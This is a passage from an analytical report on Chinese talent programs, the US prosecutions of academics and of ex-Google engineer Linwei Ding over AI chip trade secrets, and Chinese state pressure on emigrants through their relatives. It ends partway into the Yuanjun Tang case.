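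Rowe examined the professors' cases in the William & Mary Law Review and found that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage, although people had labelled them spies. Rowe writes that almost all of them had been convicted of some crime, so the lack of an espionage charge hardly means they had done nothing wrong. ITIF argues that economic espionage was a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, in companies as well as universities, but the charges against these professors do not support that claim.

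The department closed the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no decision based on prejudice but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression of bias. Prosecutions over hidden ties continued. In May 2026, for instance, investigators accused Chuan Wang, a former University of Michigan researcher, of claiming modest jobs on his visa applications when he was publicly known in China for his military drones (Terrill, 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*). The allegation concerns what he told visa officials, not a funder.

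### Charles Lieber

Lieber was the most famous scientist the initiative prosecuted. He had led Harvard's chemistry department, and his projects there had received more than $8 million from the Defense Department since 2009. In 2011 he became a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology, and a year later he got a Thousand Talents contract. Prosecutors said the university promised him a salary of up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In return he was to work for the university at least nine months a year, and to publish and apply for patents in its name.

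Lieber broke the law by hiding his contract and income from China, not by signing the contract. In April 2018 Defense Department investigators asked him about the Thousand Talents Program, and he said that nobody had ever asked him to join. After NIH put similar questions to Harvard, he misled the university, which told NIH in January 2019 that he had never taken part. He also left income from Wuhan off his tax returns and failed to report a Chinese bank account.

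In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts. Two were for false statements to the government and four were for tax and bank-reporting offences, although Fox News describes all six as related to lying about the Wuhan contract. He had told FBI agents that he wanted to win a Nobel Prize. Kirton (2026) reported for Reuters that he spent two days in prison and six months under house arrest, paid a $50,000 fine and owed the tax authorities $33,600. His lawyers had told the court that he had an incurable lymphoma, then in remission.

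While Lieber was still under court supervision in 2024, a judge let him travel to China at least three times, once for "employment networking". He arrived in Shenzhen on 28 April 2025, around the time his supervision ended, and within days became founding director of i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute for connecting electronics to the brain. *Charles M. Lieber*, his page at SMART, the Shenzhen academy that runs the institute, also lists an affiliation with Tsinghua University's graduate school in the city. Kirton found that he now has access to a site with 2,000 primate cages and has chip-making equipment worth about $2 million. At Harvard he shared such equipment with many other researchers. One of his Harvard co-authors has joined him.

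Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Kirton that Lieber was "Exhibit A" for how inadequate American legal tools are. If the aim was to keep Lieber's knowledge out of China, the prosecution failed. It may have helped Shenzhen recruit him, because a convicted scientist in his sixties had few comparable offers at home. But the court convicted him of lying and tax offences, and was never asked whether he had given China anything he had no right to share. His current job is public and, as far as anyone has shown, legal.

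### Three cases that failed

Lieber lied in answer to direct questions from federal investigators. Prosecutors had a much harder time in cases where the alleged lie was an omission from a form.

Anming Hu, a Chinese-Canadian engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the initiative. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, alleging that he had hidden a post at Beijing University of Technology while working on NASA grants. A 2011 law bars NASA from funding joint work with China. During the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information in the investigation, which had begun as a search for a spy. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count. NASA had received the research it paid for, and prosecutors had not shown that Hu meant to cheat it.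 He returned to his laboratory in February 2022.

In January 2021, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of hiding from the Energy Department that he had Chinese posts and funding. His colleagues were outraged almost at once, which The Wire China contrasts with the reaction to Lieber's case. MIT's president said that a large part of the money had come to the institute under an agreement with a Chinese university and was not Chen's own. The government dropped the case before trial a year later, after the Energy Department told prosecutors that its application form did not require Chen to list the posts and that knowing about them would not have changed its decision to fund him.

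The case of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, is harder to judge because he did hide his dealings with a Chinese university. In 2017 he applied for a Changjiang professorship at Fuzhou University, and the next spring he and Fuzhou exchanged drafts of a five-year, full-time contract. He asked a colleague in Kansas how to divide his time between two universities but said the other one was in Germany. He recruited students for Fuzhou and had an assistant find prices for laboratory equipment. In September 2018 he left the outside commitments section of the University of Kansas's annual form blank. He spent most of his time in China from that December until his arrest in August 2019.

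The investigation began after a visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". He ignored her, and she sent the bureau an anonymous tip, then more accusations under other people's names. Judge Moritz (2024), in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, writes that the FBI found no evidence of espionage. Prosecutors instead charged him with ten counts over the Fuzhou post. They dropped two before trial, and the jury acquitted him of four. The trial judge threw out three of the four convictions because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to take anyone's money or property. The remaining conviction was for a false statement, the blank section on the form.

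The appeals court reversed that conviction in July 2024 by two to one. A false statement to the government is a crime only if it is "material", meaning that it could influence a decision an agency has to make. Kansas had last applied for federal money for Tao in 2017, and the agencies had approved the grants before he filled in the form, so there was no pending funding decision that the blank section could have changed. Judge Mary Briscoe dissented, saying it was enough that the agencies, which were still paying for Tao's research, would want to know about such a commitment when awarding grants. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that Tao's statement was false, so the reversal did not establish that he had been honest with his university.

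Tao has not got his job back, and in April 2026 he took a post without tenure in Arizona. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former professor sues KU after university accused him of Chinese espionage* (2026), he sued the university for discrimination in 2025 and filed a second lawsuit in July 2026, in which he accuses it of retaliation and objects to a review board made up of staff without tenure.

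### The cases nearest to AI

None of the scientists in the best-known trials worked mainly on AI. The conviction closest to the field is that of Turab Lookman, a physicist who used machine learning to search for new materials at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. In November 2017 a counterintelligence officer asked him about the Thousand Talents Program, and he denied that anyone had recruited him or that he had applied. In January 2020 he pleaded guilty to one false statement and admitted that he had applied to the program for personal compensation. A judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on classified or other material from the laboratory. As with Lieber, the case was strong because an official had asked him directly.

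Song-Chun Zhu, who is far better known in AI, directed a leading AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and returned to China in September 2020. The Washington Times (2024) reports that he has since run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and an AI institute attached to two universities in the city. *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, a Newsweek investigation (Tatlow, 2023), found that the US government had awarded at least $30 million for research he led, and that Pentagon funding continued while he was setting up a parallel institute in China.

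In January 2024, Republican committee chairs in Congress asked UCLA, NSF and the Defense Department for documents about Zhu's grants. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) repeated Newsweek's findings that he had joined a talent program and taken a post at a Beijing university that supports military research. It also noted that a project he had led received $1.2 million from the US Navy's research office in 2021, after he had left. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that Zhu joined the program in 2010, ten years before his move. The Defense Department replied that many researchers worked on the grants, so some of the later money may have gone to colleagues who stayed in California.

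Any judgment of Zhu depends mostly on whether he told UCLA and his funders about the talent program, and whether their rules at the time required him to. NSF told Newsweek that it learned of risks in his foreign ties "near the end range" of his funding, which suggests that it did not know for years but doesn't explain why. The lawmakers questioned the government's decision to keep funding him, and no prosecutor has publicly charged him with a crime. His move to Beijing was lawful, and CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* calls his circumstances "not atypical" among AI scientists, citing Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive who left for Tsinghua University the same year.

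XiaoFeng Wang, a computer scientist at Indiana University, has fared much worse, though there is much less against him on the public record. He led a large NSF project on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. In February 2025 the university told him that someone had accused him of naming the wrong lead researcher on a grant and leaving out some of his co-authors. It also looked into whether he had disclosed Chinese funding. In March he said he was taking a job elsewhere, and the university locked him out of his office and email. On 28 March it fired him by email, and federal agents searched his two homes the same day. The university had already fired his wife, a programmer in its library. Rumours spread that the couple had been arrested, but their lawyer told Reuters that neither had been detained and that they faced no pending charges (Vicens, *Cybersecurity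 professor targeted by FBI has not been detained, lawyer says*).

A judge unsealed the search warrant applications in October 2025. They showed that agents were looking for evidence of research-funding fraud. Nothing in them indicated a spying investigation, and they made no allegation against Wang's wife. The sworn statements giving the grounds for the search remained secret. Wang's department chair said that another researcher had applied for a Chinese grant in 2017 or 2018 without Wang's knowledge, and that Wang had given the university information supporting this. Prosecutors had not charged Wang or his wife by October 2025, and no charge has become public since. Wang moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in July 2025 and now heads its computing division.

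The case of Tao Li, a professor, drew less attention but may have mattered more to American computer science, because he helped decide which research to fund. As an NSF program officer from 2015 to 2017, he oversaw grants for work on hardware, software and algorithms. According to *Professor's alleged role in China programmes leads to ban from US funding* (2026), NSF's inspector general concluded that he took part in two Chinese talent plans during that time without disclosing them. A separate set of documents links him to grants for at least seven other scientists who allegedly hid their own membership of one of the plans, called Dragon Star. A former CIA analyst said the FBI warned NSF's leaders about him in 2019, but NSF did not act until about seven years later, when it banned him from US funding. Program officers also read proposals for unpublished research, so a hidden foreign commitment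 is more serious for them than for ordinary grant holders. The reported findings do not establish that he passed any proposals on.

### What non-disclosure shows about technology loss

When a scientist hides a foreign post, a funder cannot consider it in deciding whom to fund. If NIH had known that a scientist already had a Chinese grant for the same project, it could have given the money to somebody else. This harms the funder even if no knowledge leaves the country, and it accounts for much of what the NIH inquiries documented.

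Non-disclosure is much weaker evidence that a scientist stole technology. The FBI, which investigates espionage, referred 53 scientists to NIH, but the three convictions from all 273 cases were for false statements or tax offences. Much academic research is also meant for publication, and getting early access to publishable results is not the same as obtaining a trade secret.

People also hide second jobs for ordinary reasons. Tao told a colleague that hiding the Fuzhou offer would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it, and was presumably worried about losing his post in Kansas. Lieber wanted recognition and did not report the money. To show that a scientist also passed on technology, an investigator needs evidence of the transfer, such as copied files, shipped samples or an unpublished method that turns up in another laboratory.

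The small number of espionage charges does not prove that little technology was transferred, because prosecutors choose charges they can prove. It is easier to show a jury that a scientist left something off a form than to prove what the scientist said in a conversation in Wuhan.

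## Have talent programs led to the theft of AI technology?

Prosecutors could often prove that the professors had hidden a job, but not that any technology had been lost. They had much better evidence against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files and later applied to a talent program in Shanghai. His case is a good test of whether such programs lead to theft, because prosecutors could date both the copying and the application.

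### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where the company trains its AI models, so he had access to detailed descriptions of how those centres work. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) groups what he took into seven categories of trade secrets. These include the design of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the systems Google builds from other companies' graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

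Ding took the designs of the machines that train Google's models, not the models' weights. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. At trial, the government's experts said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer.

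Ding copied the designs by pasting text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said his method helped him avoid immediate detection. A new PDF presumably looked less suspicious than the original file. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the government's count, he transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages.

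Prosecutors claimed only 105 of these documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers argued that even these did not qualify, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed part of the contents. The indictment had described access as limited to staff whose jobs required it. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but if the defence's figure is right, access to some of Google's chip designs was much broader than the indictment described.

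Google caught Ding because it noticed that he had uploaded a later, smaller batch of files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave the company. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files. Google found those only after it learned on 29 December that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched its logs and reviewed security footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

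### A job offer, a start-up and then a talent plan

The indictment and the trial evidence give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first files |
| From 13 June 2022 | Emails discuss an offer to make him chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Beijing company |
| From December 2022 | He meets investors in China to raise money for Rongshu |
| April or early May 2023 | He uploads the last of the main batch |
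| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai company, and applies to the start-up program MiraclePlus |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | He applies to a Shanghai talent plan, downloads the stolen files to his own computer and resigns |

Rongshu offered him a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. The salary was more than three times what the standard part-time Thousand Talents award paid for a month in China. He never told Google about either company.

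Ding's copying fits his business plans closely. Prosecutors said in closing arguments that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). A Zhisuan document he circulated in November 2023 said the company had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyer answered that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

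Ding applied to the talent plan about nineteen months after he started copying files and at least seven months after he uploaded the last of the main batch. By then he already had a company and an investor. The Shanghai city government sponsored the plan, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In his application, Ding promised that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors described his application but did not mention an award.

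### Why the espionage verdict fell

In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding only with theft, on four counts. In February 2025 a grand jury returned a new indictment that added economic espionage, with seven counts of each offence, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal Proprietary AI Technology*. The talent application was part of the prosecutors' case that he meant to help the Chinese government.

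Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News reports that he ruled the law does not require a government to have taken part, so a thief could commit economic espionage without any official knowing about it.

Even so, Chhabria was doubtful early on. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two months later, he wrote that the prosecutors' claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", Law360 reports.

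The jury disagreed and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial and about three hours of deliberation. Prosecutors had shown that he quoted Chinese AI policy to investors and that Zhisuan planned to sell to government agencies and universities. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* adds that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

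Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the whole plan as early as May 2022.

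The prosecutors also argued that the uploads were part of one continuing crime that lasted until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he clearly wanted to do business with the Chinese state. But Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April, and he said prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

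On 29 June, Chhabria refused to order a new trial and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft convictions stand. He found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). At most, Chhabria concluded, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023.

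Chhabria called Ding's case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360. Two lawyers conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he stole for a foreign government. Ding may have had the Chinese state in mind from the start in 2022, as Boome argued, but prosecutors had no evidence from that time to show it.

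### The "first AI espionage conviction"

After the verdict, FBI official Roman Rozhavsky called it "the first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". Ding was acquitted of those charges less than seven months later. In October 2026, two months after the acquittal, China Money Network was still describing him as convicted of economic espionage.

A court convicted him of stealing trade secrets about AI hardware and software. Another engineer had already been convicted of a theft close to AI, in a case that involved no foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from the company before he joined Uber. He was sentenced to eighteen months in prison, and President Trump later pardoned him.

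### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Both amounts are far below the legal maximum. Chhabria may have deliberately kept the prison term under a year, because a full-year sentence for theft can make a foreign citizen much easier to deport.

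The Justice Department has appealed to restore Ding's espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors normally can't appeal an acquittal, but a jury had already convicted Ding of espionage, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. That may be too pessimistic about the government's chances, because the appeals court will decide afresh whether any rational jury could have convicted him and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

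On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. MiraclePlus, which IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) describes as a venture capital firm, had given Zhisuan seed money for a 7 percent stake. The three connected entities are MiraclePlus's funds and a related partnership.

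The executive branch can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so they don't strengthen the case that Ding was working for Beijing. If anything, they fit the judge's account, since the department targeted a start-up and its investors. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Three thefts outside AI

Talent programs had a larger part in some other thefts. In the clearest example, Xiaorong You, a chemist who worked for Coca-Cola and then for Eastman Chemical in Tennessee, stole formulas for BPA-free coatings for the inside of drink cans. Prosecutors alleged that she had agreed with the manager of a Chinese company to supply the secrets if his company helped her win a Thousand Talents award and gave her a share in a new coatings business.

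The new business received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants, including money from a Thousand Talents award. A jury convicted You of economic espionage and theft in 2021, and the judge sentenced her to fourteen years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence because of errors in calculating the loss. The award was part of the plan while the theft was going on, which prosecutors could never show for Ding. But she also stood to own a share of a company that would sell the coatings, and she might have stolen the formulas for that alone.

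Prosecutors said that Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, applied repeatedly to talent programs between 2014 and 2022 while working for American technology and defence companies. In one early proposal he offered to develop chips like those his employer made. In a 2019 email he wrote that he had taken a risk by travelling to China for the programs, because he worked for an American military contractor.

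The theft Gong was convicted of came later, in the spring of 2023, at a research company in the Los Angeles area. He transferred more than 3,600 files, including some on technology for detecting missile launches and for helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice. He applied to the talent programs before the theft, so they could have prompted it. But he took many of the files after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors, and a new job is an ordinary motive for an engineer to steal. Applying to the programs over several years may have led him to see his employers' designs as something he could offer in China, even if no program requested these particular files.

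The order of events is less clear for Hongjin Tan, a scientist at the oil company Phillips 66 in Oklahoma. He copied research files on a product that his employer valued at more than $1 billion, and resigned in December 2018, saying he was going back to China to look after his ageing parents. Investigators then found a contract on his laptop for a job with a Chinese company that worked on battery materials. Tan pleaded guilty in 2019 and received two years in prison. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in a 2020 speech that Tan had also applied to the Thousand Talents Program, but he didn't say whether Tan applied before copying the files, and the job contract is enough to explain the theft without the program.

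### Thefts with no talent program

An engineer at an AI company can also find buyers for its secrets in the United States. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, the American rival that allegedly stood to benefit. The lawsuit is only one side's account, but it describes much the same behaviour as the Ding case: an engineer who expects to change jobs copies files from his current employer.

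In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its model weights. The accusation alone is not evidence of a state's involvement, because a hidden recorder could be useful to a competitor or an employee with a grievance as well as to a foreign intelligence service.

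### Did the programs cause the thefts?

A talent program could cause a theft directly if a recruiter asked for secrets or promised an award in return for them. You's case comes closest, although a company manager, not a government recruiter, made the bargain. No such request or promise emerged in Ding's case, and he had been copying files for a year and a half before he wrote his application.

An engineer might also steal because he expects a program to reward him later. The order of events doesn't rule this out, since Ding could have known in 2022 that Shanghai gave money to people like him. To support that explanation, prosecutors would need evidence from the time of the copying, such as a saved application form or a message to his business partner about state grants. Their evidence from that period was a job offer from one private company and plans for another.

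These cases also don't show how much theft the programs cause overall. This section includes Gong, You and Tan because each had a connection to a program, and prosecutors have good reason to mention such connections. Levandowski stole without one. Measuring the programs' effect would require comparing how often participants steal with how often similar engineers outside the programs do, and convictions are far too few and too selective for that.

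The programs probably contribute to theft mainly by making it more profitable. Stolen supercomputer designs are worth little to an engineer who can't afford to build the machine, and a government grant can supply some of the money. Ding was seeking such support when he applied to a talent program in Shanghai, and You's company received it. A program can therefore make stealing more attractive without asking anyone to steal, especially if it doesn't check where an applicant's technology came from.

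The talent plan would have been a poor warning sign for Google, though. Ding had not yet applied to it when he uploaded his first files in May 2022. His talks with Rongshu started within weeks, but Rongshu was a private company offering him a job, so a check for talent program membership would have missed them.

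## How do states put pressure on people abroad through their relatives?

Prosecutors at Ding's trial portrayed him as a thief motivated by money, and nobody suggested that anyone had threatened his family. The people who report such threats are mostly critics of their governments. China Targets, a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 42 media partners, drew on interviews with 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted for their criticism, including dissidents, Hong Kong activists, Uyghurs and Tibetans. Half of those interviewed said that police or state security officers had intimidated and questioned their relatives.

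### From a visit to a penalty

Officials in China can usually find a person's family easily, because the household registration system records who belongs to which family and where. They can also identify the person abroad quickly. Amnesty International's *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024) describes a student, whom it calls Rowan, who went to a commemoration of the Tiananmen killings without giving her name or posting about it. Within hours, security officials had contacted her father in China and told him to "educate his daughter". Officers showed another student's parents transcripts of his WeChat conversations with the family. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain, found spying networks among Uyghurs in Türkiye that were organised by home district. In these networks, the police back home worked with Chinese diplomatic missions and local informants.

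An officer then visits or calls. Jiang Shengda, an artist who leads a small group of Chinese activists in Paris, told ICIJ that plainclothes officers had been seeing his parents in Beijing for months before Xi Jinping's trip to France in May 2024. They turned up at all hours or made the parents come to teahouses and private rooms in restaurants. Their tone was usually polite. On the day of a demonstration in Paris, they demanded that his father meet them in the middle of the night. They warned, without explaining what they meant, that if Jiang embarrassed Xi, "it'd be difficult for us to handle".

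Relatives pass the request on, often sincerely, because such a visit frightens them. Nuria Zyden, a Uyghur activist in Dublin, had not heard from her mother for ten years when her mother called to ask why she had gone to a Uyghur congress in Sarajevo. A local official had supplied the WeChat number. The following January, an officer called Zyden directly and spoke gently, as though he were looking after the family.

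A leaked 84-slide presentation from the police of Tekes County in Xinjiang, dated 2013, describes eighteen methods for controlling "key individuals". One is the "emotional influence of kinship", which means getting parents, children or a spouse to talk the person out of activism. Another, "pulling the ladder out of the house", means refusing to let activists abroad come back, and "cutting off oxygen" means reducing their income. The slides come from one county and deal with domestic security, but the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found officers using similar tactics on people overseas when it compared the slides with its interviews, secretly recorded interrogations, and calls and messages between eleven security officers and nine targets.

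If the person abroad carries on, the state punishes their relatives. A student in Europe told Amnesty International that police often call her parents and make it hard for them to travel abroad. Two days after Carmen Lau, an activist in Britain, joined a protest in London, Hong Kong police kept her aunt and uncle at a station for about five hours. Some relatives go to prison. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Your Family Will Suffer* describes a woman abroad who believes Chinese security services detained members of her family to punish her for her defiance. Such a motive is hard to confirm in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained more than a million people, most of whom had no activist in the family.

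Officials can also offer favours, such as a visa, a visit home or money for the family. They can use permission to travel as either a favour or a threat. In one recorded interrogation, an officer told the parent of someone living in the United States that if their child kept writing about politics, China would either refuse the child entry or never let the child leave again.

### Exit bans and the intelligence law

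The second half of that threat describes an exit ban, an official order that stops someone from leaving a country. China's exit and entry law lets officials stop citizens who might endanger national security, and foreigners with unresolved lawsuits. The 2018 Supervision Law also lets anti-corruption investigators stop people connected to a suspect, supposedly to keep them from fleeing. In *Trapped*, a 2023 report, Safeguard Defenders estimated that tens of thousands of people were under exit bans at any one time. Most of these bans probably concern debts and lawsuits, and many people discover them only at the airport. Reported travel limits on staff at Chinese AI companies are a related form of control.

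The case of Victor and Cynthia Liu shows how an exit ban can put pressure on someone abroad. The two American siblings flew to China with their mother in June 2018 to see a sick grandfather. Officials detained the mother and would not let her children leave. The siblings said the aim was to bring back their father, Liu Changming, a former bank official wanted over a $1.4 billion fraud, although he had cut off contact with them years before. China's foreign ministry said that all three had Chinese identity documents and were suspects themselves. The siblings left China in September 2021, and their father had still not returned.

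The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is better known but less useful to a police officer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The US House Committee on Homeland Security interprets this as requiring all Chinese citizens, even those born as American citizens, to help in every aspect of intelligence work. Article 10 lets the agencies operate abroad as well as at home, which gives this reading some support.

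Lawyers for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei argued for a much narrower reading in 2018, saying that the law did not reach the company's foreign subsidiaries and pointing to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such arguments miss the point because nobody in China could realistically go to court to refuse the security services.

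Clarke's reply is persuasive for people inside China but settles little about Mei Zhao in San Francisco. If she has settled in America and become a US citizen, China's nationality law no longer counts her as Chinese, and the intelligence law's duty on citizens does not cover her. China does treat some American-born children of its citizens as Chinese, so the committee's claim is partly right. If she still has a Chinese passport, the intelligence law may formally apply to her, but no Chinese official can enforce it in California. Her parents, however, are Chinese citizens living in Hangzhou, and on either reading of the law an officer can ask them to call her.

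### How good the evidence is

ICIJ's interviews are much better evidence of how pressure through relatives works than of how often Chinese emigrants face it. Reporters looked for people the authorities had already targeted, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for Chinese emigrants in general. ICIJ says the reporters checked interviewees' stories against recordings, officers' messages and screenshots before counting the tactics.

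Amnesty International interviewed 32 Chinese students who had attended universities in eight countries in western Europe and North America between 2018 and 2023. Ten said officials had targeted their families to stop them criticising the government. The sample is small, drawn from an estimated 900,000 Chinese students abroad, and Amnesty International does not present this result as a rate. Few of the students could prove who had followed or photographed them at protests. They had firmer evidence about the pressure on their families, because relatives could tell them what officials had said.

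The pressure often works, but not always. Jiang ignored his mother's calls and gave his speech, but he said other members of his group had quit after police approached their families. Rowan went to a vigil more than a year after the first warning, and the authorities contacted her father again. Several students cut off all contact with their families to protect them. This stops the state from passing messages through relatives, but few people would choose to make that sacrifice.

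China denies all of these allegations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, told ICIJ that they were "groundless" and that China does not target dissidents abroad. In 2026, according to ICIJ's *‘Escalating efforts’*, the embassy again said that a handful of countries and organisations had fabricated them. Chinese officials have defended the pursuit of fugitives as "normal law enforcement and judicial cooperation". The published statements don't address the recorded interrogations, which are the hardest evidence to dispute.

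### Operation Fox Hunt

China's police ministry began Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring home people accused of corruption and financial crimes, some of whom may well be guilty. Because China has no extradition treaty with the United States, its police rely on "persuading" people there to return, often by going to their relatives first.

Safeguard Defenders used official figures in *Involuntary Returns* (2022) to count nearly 10,000 people brought back to China since 2014 under Fox Hunt and a wider campaign, Sky Net. Very few were formally extradited. The group described three other main methods: pressure on relatives in China, direct approaches to the target abroad, and kidnapping. It found stronger evidence of family penalties in a separate campaign against telephone fraud, in which Chinese police said they had persuaded 230,000 suspects to return between April 2021 and July 2022. Local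 governments had published notices threatening the suspects' families with penalties such as limits on where their children could go to school. The police had reason to report large numbers, and the totals don't show how many people returned because of a threat.

American prosecutors have won convictions for this kind of pressure. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make Xu Jin, a former Wuhan official living in New Jersey, return to China. In 2017 the organisers flew in Xu's 82-year-old father to warn Xu that the family would suffer if he stayed, and followed the father to find out where Xu lived. The next year two men left a note at Xu's door promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison.

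Xu stayed in America. One of the convicted men, retired New York police sergeant Michael McMahon, said he had thought he was working for a private company trying to recover money. A judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in November 2025. The prosecution proved a good deal about how the campaign worked, including its use of Xu's father. But the campaign's purpose was to make Xu return, and nobody asked him for information.

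### Yuanjun Tang

Chinese officials got information from Yuanjun Tang by offering him a way to see his family. Tang had spent years in a Chinese prison for his part in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. He escaped to Taiwan in 2002, received asylum in the United States and settled in Queens, New York. There he ran a pro-democracy organisation and joined monthly protests outside the Chinese consulate. As a known dissident, he could not freely visit China.

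According to the FBI's complaint in *United States of America v. Yuanjun Tang* (U.S. Department of Justice), Tang began looking in 2018 for a way to visit his relatives. An acquaintance gave him the password to an email account that an officer of the Ministry of State Security also used. Tang and the officer wrote to each other in unsent drafts, which makes messages harder to intercept.

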